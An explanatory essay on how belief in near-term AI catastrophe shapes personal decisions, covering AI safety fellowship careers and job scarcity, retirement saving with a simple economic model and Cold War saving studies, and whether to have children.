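In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a recently qualified doctor in India said he thought he would more likely than not be dead by his forties. He stayed in medicine but ruled out specialist training longer than ten years. He also preferred psychiatry to radiology or surgery, because he expected patients would still want a human.

He reasoned that if AI advanced very quickly, it would either fix everything or kill everyone, and he lacked the maths to influence which happened. His choice of specialty would matter only if progress were slow enough for years of mass unemployment to come first. He thought this slower scenario less likely than not, but planned for it because it was the only one in which his plans could help him.

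People who quit their jobs to work on alignment are also planning for the futures in which their choices matter. They believe they can affect what happens if AI advances quickly, but the doctor believes he can't. Two people could therefore agree on p(doom) and timelines and still make opposite career choices. The doctor did try to spread the word online, where he thought he could contribute more than by donating part of his salary.

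Others in the discussion had considered a change but not made one. One planned to keep his ordinary job, retire early and then do something useful in AI safety. He had thought about moving sooner but said that giving up his financial cushion would make him anxious. He also liked his job and suspected that it kept him grounded. Another said that if AI had sped up a year or two earlier, when they had no other responsibilities, they might have devoted their life to AI safety. By the time it did, they were fully committed to a different project.

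This evidence doesn't show how often a high estimate changes a career. 80,000 Hours has been collecting career information from people in AI safety since 2024, but Bene could find no published totals by type of employment. Even a complete census of the field would leave out people outside it, such as the doctor.

### Thousands of applicants

Most newcomers to AI safety research try to enter through a fellowship, a temporary programme of training and supervised work. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, MATS reports that it made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants, or roughly 5%. Pivotal, another fellowship, usually accepts about 3%. Zurek found, in research she had not yet published, that many fellowships accept fewer than 3%.

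At a success rate of 3.5% per application, ten applications would give someone a 30% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. The decisions aren't independent, because a weakness that puts off one selector will often put off the next. The chance is therefore much higher than 30% for strong candidates and much lower for weak ones, and candidates may not know which group they are in.

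*Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* offers a calculator that weighs the possible benefit of applying against the applicant's time. Someone who enjoys filling in forms at the weekend might value that time at £5 an hour, and an unemployed person who hates it might value it at £200. The calculator relies on applicants' estimates of their own chances, which may be too low for capable people with imposter syndrome.

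Each fellowship rejects hundreds and sometimes thousands of applicants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all of them encourage people to apply again, and nearly half recommend BlueDot, which runs introductory courses. That recommendation may help a beginner, but it gives someone who has already taken every BlueDot course nothing new to do. A few organisations write better letters. ML4Good, which runs short training programmes, has seven versions, including one for people who narrowly missed a place.

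The wording matters because a rejection is weak evidence about fit. Selectors with thousands of applications can't spend long on each, and Zurek notes that even the best assessments only moderately predict job performance. A person who would have been useful may give up after three rejections, while another may keep applying for years because the stakes seem too high to stop.

### After the fellowship

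AI safety fellows often apply for another fellowship. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 people from nine of the more advanced fellowships. Of these, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, including 72 (11.1% of the total) who did another afterwards. The share who did another afterwards was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, a research fellowship that may serve as a stepping stone to others.

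The 11.1% probably underestimates how many people will eventually do a second fellowship, because Clay included people still on their first. But a second fellowship isn't necessarily a failure. One reader pointed out that some people need three months to change careers and others need six.

Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety. He warned that he had produced the figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, without a formal definition of AI safety work. His data came from LinkedIn, where people who left the field after a fellowship may not have listed it. MATS reports a similar share for its earlier alumni, but it is one of the most prestigious programmes. Even if accurate, the 80% figure would include people moving between temporary positions.

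About 30 people in Clay's data, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies but not explicitly on safety. If they entered the field because they feared what those companies were building, some may have helped build it, but Clay's figure doesn't show what their jobs involved.

Most MATS fellows now continue into an extension, which MATS says lasts 6–12 months. Bene cited a follow-up of 18 people five months after their extensions ended. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. The group is tiny, but its members had all got into one of the field's best-known programmes, which is highly selective, and then stayed on.

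The shortage of junior jobs helps explain such results. *AIS Hiring Snapshot (2026)* counted 69 advertised roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title. The count excluded the leading AI companies and unadvertised jobs. Zurek reports that 2,000–2,500 people were expected to finish research fellowships in 2026. Many of those fellowships are short or part-time, and some participants will return to degrees, so the field doesn't need that many vacancies, but it would still have to grow very quickly to employ most of the participants.

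Lost income depends on the gaps between jobs as well as the pay. Suppose an engineer leaves her job, spends three months on a fellowship, looks for work for four months, does another three-month fellowship and then looks for work for another two months. Even if both fellowships match her old salary, she has lost half a year's pay. Older people may also give up seniority and a professional network that took a decade to build.

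*Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* reports that quitting a job to enter AI safety often worked well for past fellows who did so. But fellows are people who got in, so this group would not include someone who quit first and then received ten rejections.

### Purpose and colleagues

People who change direction also report benefits. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 responses. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 alumni named better research or technical skills, 30 named a stronger CV and 24 named professional connections. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

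Colleagues can offer company as well as help finding the next job. Someone whose friends find AI risk ridiculous can spend the working day with people who take it seriously. One programmer in the LessWrong discussion recommended an alignment start-up in London for this reason, saying it would feel like being among "your people". He would have liked to work there but thought he lacked the ability, so he wasn't speaking from experience.

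The same closeness can become a burden. In parts of the Bay Area, people in AI safety work together, share houses and attend the same events in the evening. One person who arrived for a residency in summer 2026 had good connections and had nearly decided to reorganise their life around the field. They already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and being surrounded by the subject made it harder. They soon burned out and moved back towards a more conventional career.

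People can find a sense of purpose without working in AI safety. One participant in *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* thought he had a decent chance of dying within ten years and found this very motivating. He learned to write cryptocurrency applications, which he had long meant to do, and campaigned more for animals. Another was struck at a school reunion by how many people seemed to live without purpose. He felt more motivated and more sure of his own path, though he attributed this partly to age and wisdom.

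### What an emergency should change

People who see AI risk as an emergency sometimes put much of their ordinary life on hold. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, Anna Salamon (2022), a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, asked when that makes sense. She wrote that it depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it.

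Skipping sleep, exercise or meals gives people more time to work now but makes them less productive later. Someone with five hours to finish a task may gain by staying up, but someone with a year will probably get more done by going to bed. The same tradeoff applies to longer periods of overwork. If a researcher works at one and a half times a sustainable pace and burns out after a year, she has done 18 months' worth of work. She would have done more at a normal pace if the useful period was longer than 18 months.

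Salamon put more weight on how well people know what to do. A person who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage knows exactly how an extra shift will help. Salamon thought that people in AI safety don't know which work will turn out to matter, so they should be slow to give up skills, friendships and curiosity that could help in many situations. She suspected that many people who were burning themselves out could contribute at least as much, even over five years, by building up those general abilities.

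This is a reason not to leave a degree for the first AI-related job on offer. Salamon gave the example of people exhausting themselves on more or less random machine-learning internships because they felt they had to do something about AI risk. But it doesn't mean everyone should stay at university, since a student may learn more from a difficult project with good colleagues than from another year of lectures.

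Salamon also thought that an emergency could act as a wake-up call, as a brush with death can, and help someone drop habits and obligations that no longer make sense. She suggested looking at how people live to tell whether they have woken up or are stuck in emergency mode. People who have woken up make time for exercise, study and friends, and can still take an interest in something new. Signs of emergency mode include relying on stimulants, having no time for textbooks and living in a house that nobody else would want to live in. She opposed shelving romantic and family plans for the work, though she called this probably the hardest of her opinions to justify.

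One reader of the post recognised that emergencies also appeal to people because they remove difficult choices, such as whether to finish a degree. For a 20-year-old who is unsure what to do with her life, that relief could make short timelines more appealing than the evidence warrants.

Salamon based her advice on her own experience and people she knew, and nobody has tested whether people who keep their hobbies do better work on AI safety. Her advice is also less convincing for someone who has a specific, urgent task and good reason to think it will help. A security engineer who finds a serious flaw in an AI company's systems the week before a launch should probably work late. Salamon accepted that overwork was more plausibly worthwhile for people with better plans than most, though she had doubts even about them.

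## Saving, pensions and spending

People who leave a salaried job for a series of fellowships may save less because they earn less. Some people with high estimates have stopped paying into a pension because they doubt they will live to draw it. Others with similar estimates save as much as they can.

### Who stopped saving and who didn't

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports that he stopped contributing to his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, about ten years ago. The account was from his time at Google, so changing employers would have ended his contributions anyway, but he says he stopped saving for retirement because of the risk.

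Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a different reason in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023). He thought the long-term probability of catastrophe was substantial and wanted to be able to access his money if one came. "I would want that to be more liquid," he said. That was his reason for avoiding a particular kind of account, and he could still have saved a lot elsewhere. Americans can often withdraw money from a 401(k) early, but usually have to pay income tax and a 10% penalty.

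Sharon Korinek, who used to work in corporate finance, told Marketplace that she and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI, were taking an extra, very expensive holiday that year. They could afford it partly because they weren't saving for their children to go to college. Their reasons seem to be about the future of work rather than extinction.

Less prominent people have described similar choices online. At a party in 2022, a Londoner met an alignment researcher who said that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. The Londoner spent the next few weeks wondering whether to pay in less too. In a separate discussion of shorter timelines, one person had opted out of workplace pensions. Another had aimed to save 70% of their income but was now happy with 30–50%.

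In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, the programmer who recommended the London start-up said he had once lived very frugally to retire early. He now spends more, although he had also discovered during a break from work that not working didn't suit him. The participant who planned to retire early and then help with AI safety was still saving, but he was spending a little more freely and planning a trip to Thailand. He thought shorter timelines had only somewhat influenced the trip.

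The person who compared their shortened timelines to a terminal diagnosis also kept saving for retirement but spent more on quality of life. These accounts suggest that some people adjust their saving rather than abandon it, but people who changed nothing may be underrepresented because they had less reason to join the discussions.

Business Insider asked six AI safety experts about their finances, and the Swedish article *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* in Dagens PS reports some of their answers. David Krueger, who heads the organisation Evitable, spends no time planning his pension. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the risk of extinction within 100 years at 99.9% unless humanity fundamentally changes course. He still saves as much as possible for retirement, because he might survive and wouldn't want to be poor.

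Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, saves more because of AI. He fears he may eventually struggle to earn a living from work, so he has bought shares in companies that could benefit from the technology, including the chipmakers Micron and SK Hynix. He keeps about half of his investments in broad global index funds. If AI turns out not to matter much, he expects to lose money on the AI shares but to have many working years left to earn it back.

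### How much to save if you might not retire

A simple model shows how much the risk should matter. Suppose a person has income Y and saves an amount S for retirement. She values spending in each period by its logarithm, which means that doubling her spending adds the same benefit whether she is rich or poor. If she reaches retirement with probability p, she should choose S to maximise

ln(Y − S) + p ln(S).

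Saving one more pound costs her 1/(Y − S) in benefit today and adds an expected p/S in retirement. At the best choice these are equal, which gives

S/Y = p/(1 + p).

| Chance of reaching retirement | Best share of income to save | Reduction in saving |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | none |
| 70% | 41% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% | 82% |

A 50% risk of extinction therefore cuts saving by a third. The cut is less than half because a person who saves less would be poorer in retirement, so each pound she has then would be worth more to her.

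To use the formula, she needs the chance of catastrophe before she retires. At Maya's yearly risk of 2.2%, someone 30 years from retirement has about a 51% chance of reaching it and should save 34% of their income. Yampolskiy's estimate justifies more saving than it seems to. If the risk is the same every year, 99.9% over a century is about 6.7% a year, which leaves a 25% chance of surviving for 20 years. Someone retiring in 20 years should therefore save 20%. If the chance of surviving to retirement were only 0.1%, as his reason for saving suggests, he should save about a thousandth of his income under the model.

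The model assumes that work and retirement last equally long, so a person with no fear of extinction saves half her income. If she works for 40 years and is retired for 20, the best share of income to save is p/(2 + p). A 50% risk then reduces it from 33% to 20%, a cut of two-fifths. The interest rate doesn't affect the share in the two-period model, because a higher return makes saving more rewarding but also means she needs to save less, and with logarithmic utility the two effects cancel.

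Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, proposed a simpler rule, in which people estimate the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved. If the probability is 50%, they save half as much. His initial calculations suggested that people might need to save somewhat more than this to be as confident that their money would last, and the model above also gives a higher figure.

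After seeing new AI systems in early 2024, one reader of the Londoner's story regretted every contribution they had made to their pension. Their median timeline had moved only slightly, but they now thought advanced AI was much less likely to arrive very late. For a young person's pension, the chance that nothing drastic happens for 30 years matters more than whether advanced AI probably arrives in eight years or twelve.

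The model also leaves out existing savings. If she already has W put aside, the best amount to add is (pY − W)/(1 + p), or nothing if W is more than pY. Suppose someone 30 years from retirement puts the risk at 50% per decade. Her chance of reaching retirement is 12.5%, so she can stop saving once her savings equal an eighth of her total income over the working period. Without the risk, she would save another 44% of that income. Someone with an old retirement account may therefore be right, on her own estimate, to stop paying into it.

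*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic analysis of how the risks of individual death and human extinction affect impatience, points out that if people aren't purely selfish, having children partly protects them against their own mortality, but not against extinction. A father who expects to die at 60 may keep saving so that his daughter can inherit the money, but he loses that reason if he expects her to die at the same time. However, extinction may seem so distant and speculative that people find it easier to ignore than their own death.

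### Riches, lost wages and mistaken estimates

Elon Musk has also suggested that people may not need retirement savings in 10 or 20 years, but his reason is that he expects AI and robots to create extreme abundance. If survivors become so rich that their old savings hardly matter, p should include only the futures in which people survive and still need their savings. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 30%, abundance at 30% and a fairly ordinary retirement at 40%. She should save 29% of her income, rather than the 41% she would save if survival always meant an ordinary retirement.

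Olivia Mitchell, a pensions researcher at the Wharton School, objected that greater wealth from AI might not reach everyone. Average wealth can be high while some people still can't pay their rent, so savers need to estimate their own chance of sharing in that wealth. One optimist in *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* kept a broad index fund for this reason. He wanted to be covered if alignment succeeded, governments provided little or no basic income and money was still useful to him, though he thought that combination unlikely.

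Expecting to lose wages to AI is a reason to save more. Suppose a woman expects to work for another 30 years and then be retired for 20. Ignoring interest, she should save 40% of her income. If she learns that AI will end her wages after ten years, she has to live off her savings for 40 years and should save 80%. If there is also a 50% chance that AI kills everyone when her wages end, she should still save 67%, well above the original 40%.

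The prospect of unemployment can be a stronger reason to save than the prospect of extinction is to spend, because each saved pound is worth more to someone without a salary. Gleave and Soares can both be acting sensibly even if they agree that AI will be extremely powerful.

Saving too little and saving too much are both expensive mistakes. Suppose someone saves 9% of her income because she thinks she has only a 10% chance of reaching retirement, when she was certain to reach it. She ends up as badly off as if she had planned correctly on an income 43% lower. If she instead saves 50% when her chance was only 10%, the loss is equivalent to 32% of her income. Saving too little does more damage in this example because it leaves her very poor for half her life.

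She can allow for this without settling on one estimate. If she thinks her chance of reaching retirement is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, she should use the average, 50%, and save a third. Denkenberger adds that most people in the effective altruism movement are young enough to change their plans as they learn more.

### Workers who fear for their jobs

Economists use the term "precautionary saving" for money people set aside in case their income falls. *Policy Uncertainty and Household Savings* (Giavazzi and McMahon, 2012) found that German households saved more when uncertainty increased. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI might therefore save more too.

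The Boston Fed's 2026 brief *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* reports the opposite. It uses a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 American household heads, who answered questions in December 2024 and December 2025. Among those with jobs, the share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11% to 21%.

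Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save less. The researchers controlled for income, demographics and other differences, including whether each person's saving rate had already fallen the year before. The association was strongest among men and people over 45.

Many respondents were already short of money. In 2025, 35% of those who could afford less than the year before expected to save less, compared with 11% of those whose purchasing power hadn't fallen. Accounting for this made the estimated effect of worrying about AI slightly smaller and less certain. Among people who could afford less, the effect was nearly twice as large for those who were also worried about AI. The Boston Fed suggests that worried workers may already have been in financial difficulty, or expected to be soon.

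Timing could produce the same result. A worker who expects to be laid off in June may save more each month until then but less over the whole year, because she will have no salary in the second half.

The definition of saving is a bigger problem, because respondents gave the share of income they planned to save "rather than invest or spend". Someone who moved money from a savings account into shares because of AI, as Gleave might, would count as saving less. The survey also recorded only intentions. In the 2025 wave, only about 10% of respondents, probably no more than 130 people, feared losing their own job to AI.

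Nobody asked these workers about extinction, so the result is not evidence that fear of catastrophe makes people save less. It does show that the theory of precautionary saving can fail to predict what worried people expect to do.

### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Fear of nuclear war is a closer comparison. During the Cold War, many people thought a catastrophe was likely within a decade, and few expected mass unemployment before it or abundance after it. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war in the next ten years was 50% or higher. By 1989 that share had fallen to 29%.

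The economist Joel Slemrod thought the fear of nuclear war had affected how much Americans saved. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) added a measure of the nuclear threat to a standard statistical model of private saving in the postwar United States. Some tests used the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set closer to midnight when they think the danger has grown. Others used the amount of press coverage of nuclear war. Every test linked a greater threat to a lower saving rate, and the effect was large, but Slemrod didn't consider the evidence conclusive.

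His caution was justified, because a single country's history offers few separate changes in the threat, and tax rates, inflation and pensions were changing at the same time. The clock also reflects the views of a group of editors, which may differ from what households believed. Americans' saving rate fell during the 1990s, after the Cold War ended, when the theory would predict a rise. A booming stock market may have outweighed any relief about nuclear war.

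Slemrod later compared 19 wealthy countries in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990). Where an extra 10% of the population expected a world war, the saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. This difference is too large to be the direct effect of those people's fear. If households save 10% of their income and a tenth of them stop saving, the overall rate falls by only one point. For it to fall by 4.1 points, that tenth would have to spend 31% more than they earned. Either fear had also spread among people who didn't expect a war, or the countries differed in other ways that affected saving.

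Studying individuals avoids some of these problems. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings and more likely to be running them down. Fear of war was also associated with less favourable changes in how much people saved and with lower planned saving. The relationship remained after controls for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

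This is the best evidence that people who fear a catastrophe save less, because it links fear and saving within the same person. But it doesn't rule out a selection effect. Someone who has just lost money may become gloomier about everything, including war, and controls for personality only partly account for this. The fear was receding by 1990, so people who were still afraid may have been unusual.

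### Betting on catastrophe

The psychologist Paul Bloom heard a computer science professor tell a festival audience that there was a 99% chance AI would make humanity extinct within about ten years. Bloom later asked him whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education. The professor avoided the question, and Bloom suspected that the prediction did not affect how the professor lived.

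The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have similarly challenged people who predict catastrophe to back the prediction with money. Cowen has suggested betting against stock markets or buying investments that pay off when prices swing sharply.

The usual argument against betting on a catastrophe is that nobody can collect winnings after everyone is dead. Betting on falling share prices helps only if prices fall early enough to leave time to spend the money. The bet loses money if AI companies boom until the catastrophe, and someone who expects that might reasonably buy their shares. A trader who is right about the outcome but bets two years too early can also go bankrupt.

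Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having Caplan pay up front. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survives until 2030. Yudkowsky can therefore use the money before the bet is settled. The bet amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation.

Such a loan is attractive only to someone with a very high estimate. Ignoring ordinary impatience, a person who expects a steady income gains from borrowing $100 and repaying $200 only if she thinks her chance of surviving to repay is below 50%. If she puts the risk at 15%, she should agree to repay no more than $118, which is about 1.3% a year above inflation. Few lenders would offer her that rate and also wait 13 years for the first payment, so her failure to borrow is poor evidence that she doesn't believe her estimate. The $100 is also too small a sum to show much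 about either man's confidence.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. If investors expected extinction or enormous riches soon, they would save less and borrow more, which would raise interest rates. When they wrote, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

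One objection is that people don't prepare for extinction by going into debt. Card players who are losing often "play to their outs", meaning they plan as if the next cards will be the ones that could still save them. Yampolskiy's saving follows the same logic. Taken literally, though, the strategy gives no weight to enjoying money now. The savings formula balances present enjoyment against retirement by giving retirement less weight as survival becomes less likely.

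Bloom's challenge is strongest against estimates like the professor's. Under the formula, someone with no existing savings and a 1% chance of reaching retirement should save about 1% of their income, so ordinary pension contributions would need some other explanation. Someone who puts the risk before retirement at 15% should save 46% instead of 50%, and a friend who asked about their pension would probably never notice the difference.

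## Children, partners and family life

Someone who is unsure about AI risk can save a little less for retirement and change her mind next year. Deciding whether to have a child allows no such compromise, and if she waits too long she may not be able to have one. People with equally high risk estimates have made opposite choices about having children.

### Postponing, giving up and going ahead

One parent and their wife both wanted a second child, but in 2020 the parent put the plan on hold indefinitely. A year earlier, the parent had expected advanced AI to take about 30 years, but had since come to expect it much sooner. The parent wrote that the couple could already have had the child, and that "this sucks". In a separate discussion, someone who may be the same person said they had not had a second child because their probability of advanced AI by 2040 had risen from 30% to more than 70%.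 Both accounts are about timelines, and neither includes an estimate of the chance that AI would kill the child.

David Krueger has no children, partly because he worries about what will happen if people lose control of AI, according to Vesti.bg's *Майките срещу AI*, a Bulgarian version of the CNN article by Shammas. Another person, who expected superintelligence within five years, thought people should wait to create new lives until they understood existence better. But that person had written much the same in 2012, so short timelines can't have been the original reason.

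Others had children despite the risk. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff are among the most pessimistic forecasters, was expecting a child that year and offered this as proof of sincerity. A parent of four said AI risk would not have put them off. A woman pregnant with her second child had assumed before her first that a baby wouldn't be worth having if the world ended within a few years. A month after her first child was born, she had a sudden, deep feeling that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day.

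Many parents never made this choice, because they learned of the risk after having children. Molly Kinder, the mother who stopped on her walk home from school, is a former Brookings Institution researcher who founded an organisation on AI and jobs, but she told CNN that she reacted that morning as a mother. She cleared her schedule to write about her fears on X.

Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia, thought hard about climate change before having her son three and a half years ago, but she didn't consider AI. The risk from AI is now always at the back of her mind, though she is determined not to let it take over. A therapist from North Carolina went to Washington with Pause AI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. At meetings in congressional offices, she held up a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter and asked the staff what their bosses were doing about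 the threat. She ended every meeting in tears.

These women may not be typical, but they show that the belief can affect parents very differently once they have made the decision. Kinder and the therapist became more active, and Black concentrates on her son.

### Does a short life wrong the child?

One person had always wanted children and was reaching the age to start a family. They had told themselves to plan for futures where AI developed slowly or went well, since those were the futures where their plans mattered. This stopped working as they came to expect advanced AI sooner. They asked whether they would be to blame if AI killed their children, and whether a childhood without hope for the future could be truly happy.

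The parent of a toddler replied that as a child they had been happy because of books and games, and never thought about the future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute employee was almost offended on behalf of young children, because they thought the question treated a child's ordinary happiness as worth less than an adult's.

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise, a mother and long-standing member of the effective altruism movement, considered whether it is all right to have children despite the risk from AI. In the 1980s, a friend's parents had asked their priest the same question about nuclear war, and the priest said yes. Wise thinks that a reasonably happy life is better than none, even if it ends early, and that by the age of one most children are having a pretty good time. She therefore thinks another 5, 10 or 20 years would be well worth having for her own children.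 When she and her husband asked the older ones, they said they were glad to be alive even if humanity didn't last much longer.

The children's answer is weak evidence, because few children would tell their parents that they wished they had never been born. Wise also admits that there is no good data on how happy children are. But her conclusion depends only on the modest assumption that most childhoods are worth living. A girl who dies at nine loses the years she would otherwise have had. If her parents had decided not to have her, she would not have had those years or the first nine, so it is hard to see how they wronged her by having her.

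This answers the charge of unfairness, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to have children. Many philosophers think people have strong reasons not to create miserable lives but no comparable obligation to create happy ones. Someone who accepts both views can consider it permissible to have a child whose life would be happy but short, and still decide not to.

Wise's argument also assumes that death is the worst that could happen. She says she hasn't properly worked through what follows if the outcome is dystopia or torture instead, and she urges anyone who is undecided to think about it more than she has. One commenter expected AI to kill people quickly in most extinction scenarios, but that is a guess. A child who spent years in conditions worse than death might have a real complaint, and a happy start might not make up for it. Someone who puts the risk of such a future at 3% could therefore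 have a better reason not to have children than someone who puts the risk of sudden extinction at 30%.

### A 70% chance of reaching 18

If the yearly risk of extinction stays at 2% and a newborn faces no other danger, her chance of reaching 18 is 0.98^18, or about 70%. On average she would live through about 15 of her first 18 years. With Hubinger's 10% per decade, her chance of reaching 18 would be about 83%, and with 50% per decade it would be about 29%.

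For most of history, roughly half of all children died before adulthood. One commenter asked whether people then should have stopped having children because smallpox would probably kill them. If not, a 30% chance of an early death isn't enough on its own to make having a child wrong. A child born today would also get more years of childhood on average, because many children in earlier centuries died in their first year.

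The comparison doesn't show that those parents weighed the risk and accepted it. They had little reliable contraception, and many relied on children for labour and support in old age. Even if they thought children were worth the risk, that was partly because they expected help from the survivors, which modern parents mostly don't need.

Another commenter pointed out that smallpox threatened each child separately, while an AI catastrophe would kill a whole family at once. In a family with four children, each with an independent 50% chance of growing up, the chance that at least one would do so was 94% (1 − 0.5^4). With a 2% yearly risk of extinction, that chance is about 70% no matter how many children the parents have. A couple who mainly want someone to outlive them therefore have less reason for hope than each child's chance of survival suggests. But extinction would not leave parents to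 live on and grieve, as the deaths of children did in the past.

### Could the parent bear it?

If everyone dies together, a parent's suffering comes beforehand, as dread. Several commenters thought this dread was a serious harm. One, who had no children, had noticed that parents describe feeling more protective of their children than of anyone else, and expected people who thought their child would die too to suffer much more anguish. This fits the reaction of Kinder, who said it was the first time she had felt real fear of something outside her control.

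A parent in the other discussion disagreed, because any child will die eventually, with or without AI. This parent had not been mourning a daughter in advance and saw no reason to start. The reply is sound but incomplete, because most parents expect to die before their children. Dread of a child's death in the next ten years is harder to set aside than the knowledge that everyone dies eventually.

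How much a parent suffers probably depends on how often the thought comes to mind. This seemed true of the person who felt better during periods away from the subject. Black and the North Carolina therapist both think the danger is real, but only Black describes it as background noise. Someone who already panics about her own death has more reason to worry about the thought recurring than someone who can put the risk at 20% and still sleep well.

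The commenter who refused to mourn in advance asked the would-be parent to imagine the opposite mistake, giving up on children out of fear when no catastrophe comes. A childless 50-year-old who had wanted a family would also have to live with a loss, perhaps for decades. That regret becomes more likely as the chance of survival rises.

Children also demand the most work when they are very young. If a parent finds the first few years exhausting and enjoys the later ones, a catastrophe could come after most of the work and before most of the enjoyment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute employee thought that someone who put a lot of weight on disaster within two years had good reason not to spend those years pregnant or with an infant.

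A rough calculation might assume that each of a child's first three years takes away one unit of the parent's happiness and each of the next 15 adds one. Without any risk of catastrophe, the parent gains 12 units by the child's 18th birthday. A yearly risk of 2% reduces the expected gain to about nine. The gain disappears only at a yearly risk of around 20%, which implies almost a 90% chance of catastrophe within a decade. At most high estimates, then, hard early years are a poor reason to avoid having a child. The woman who was glad of her baby after a month might add that the early years are less hard than the calculation assumes, though some parents find them much worse than they expected.

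### Time taken from preventing the catastrophe

Someone who works on AI safety might do less of that work after having a baby, even though AI threatens the baby too. One commenter considered this a large part of the question of whether to have a child, and decided that it counted against having one in their own case.

Wise accepts that parenting takes time, and she doesn't really believe theories that it makes people more productive or motivated, especially mothers. She thinks people can reasonably claim the right to make big personal decisions as they like, even if their work suffers somewhat, or decide that they care more about the work than about a fulfilling private life. But she objects to a field in which staying childless becomes a way to prove dedication. If ambitious 25-year-olds think that employers expect it, some will give up having a family to show they are dedicated, whether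 or not the extra hours help anyone.

The argument applies to few people. Krueger runs an organisation that tries to stop the development of more powerful AI, so his time may matter. The content writer who could see no way to help wouldn't reduce the risk by staying childless. Even a researcher who stays childless gains only the hours she then spends on useful work. Salamon, who opposed shelving family plans for an emergency, doubted that people in the field knew which work was useful. Parents can also recover some of the time by spending a lot on childcare. Wise mentions this option and thinks it is still better for the children than never existing.

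Some people argue the reverse and count a child's future contribution as a benefit. One commenter thought that teaching interested students was a more reliable way to get such contributions. If timelines are short, the child would contribute almost nothing anyway, since a baby born in 2026 won't be able to do research before the 2040s. The same commenter thought it was wrong to make personal happiness depend on impact, and warned that outsiders think worse of a movement that expects such sacrifices.

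### Waiting to see

Waiting a few years to have a child looks like a compromise. A couple who wait can go ahead with less fear if AI turns out well or progress stalls, and if AI turns out badly, they will at least not have brought a child into that world.

Whether waiting helps depends on what the couple expect to learn. If the yearly risk is always 2%, they learn nothing from five years without a catastrophe. A child born after those five years has the same 70% chance of reaching 18 as a child born before them.

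Waiting is more useful to people who aren't sure how high the risk is. Suppose a couple think the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.2% a year. Averaging the two cases, a child born now has a 56% chance of reaching 18. After five years without a catastrophe, the couple should lower the probability of the higher figure from 50% to 37%, and a child born then would have a 66% chance. A couple who found 56% unacceptable may well feel the same about 66% and decide to wait again. They could learn faster from other evidence, such as a proven way to control very capable AI, but they could also learn that the danger is worse than they thought.

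Fertility declines while people wait. In 2015 Dik Habbema and colleagues simulated couples' fertility to estimate when they should start trying to conceive. For a 90% chance of having one child without IVF, a couple should start by the time the woman is 32, and for two children, by the time she is 27. With IVF, those ages rise to 35 and 31. A 26-year-old woman who wants one child can therefore wait five years with little effect on her chances, whereas a 36-year-old who does the same may never have one. The person who started one of the discussions asked what to do if waiting several years wasn't an option, as is the case for many women in their late thirties.

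Short timelines can even be a reason to have children sooner. One commenter advised people who were going to have children anyway to have them soon, because the good years would be more likely to arrive in time. Rapid changes in AI might also demand a lot of parents' attention, which they could spare more easily once their children were older. So two couples with the same timelines could sensibly make opposite choices, depending on whether they have already decided they want a child.

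### When a partner or relative disagrees

Partners who disagree about how much to put into a pension can compromise, but both must agree to have a child. If a woman puts the risk at 60% and refuses to have a baby, her husband, who puts it at 2%, goes without a child because of a forecast he doesn't believe. A long enough postponement has the same result. If she agrees, she takes on a fear that he can't share.

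The person who asked about waiting also wanted advice on how to discuss children and AI with someone who knew nothing of the arguments. The conversation is awkward to start because a partner may hear a prediction about AI as an excuse not to have a family. Some people probably use AI to justify a choice they would have made anyway. One commenter who had seen dozens of these discussions thought people nearly always did what they wanted and justified it afterwards.

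Couples can suffer even when they agree. The parent who postponed a second child was spending two-thirds of the time in San Francisco for work, while the rest of the family lived in Boston. The parent wrote that with 30-year timelines, they would probably have settled in Boston, even if their work suffered.

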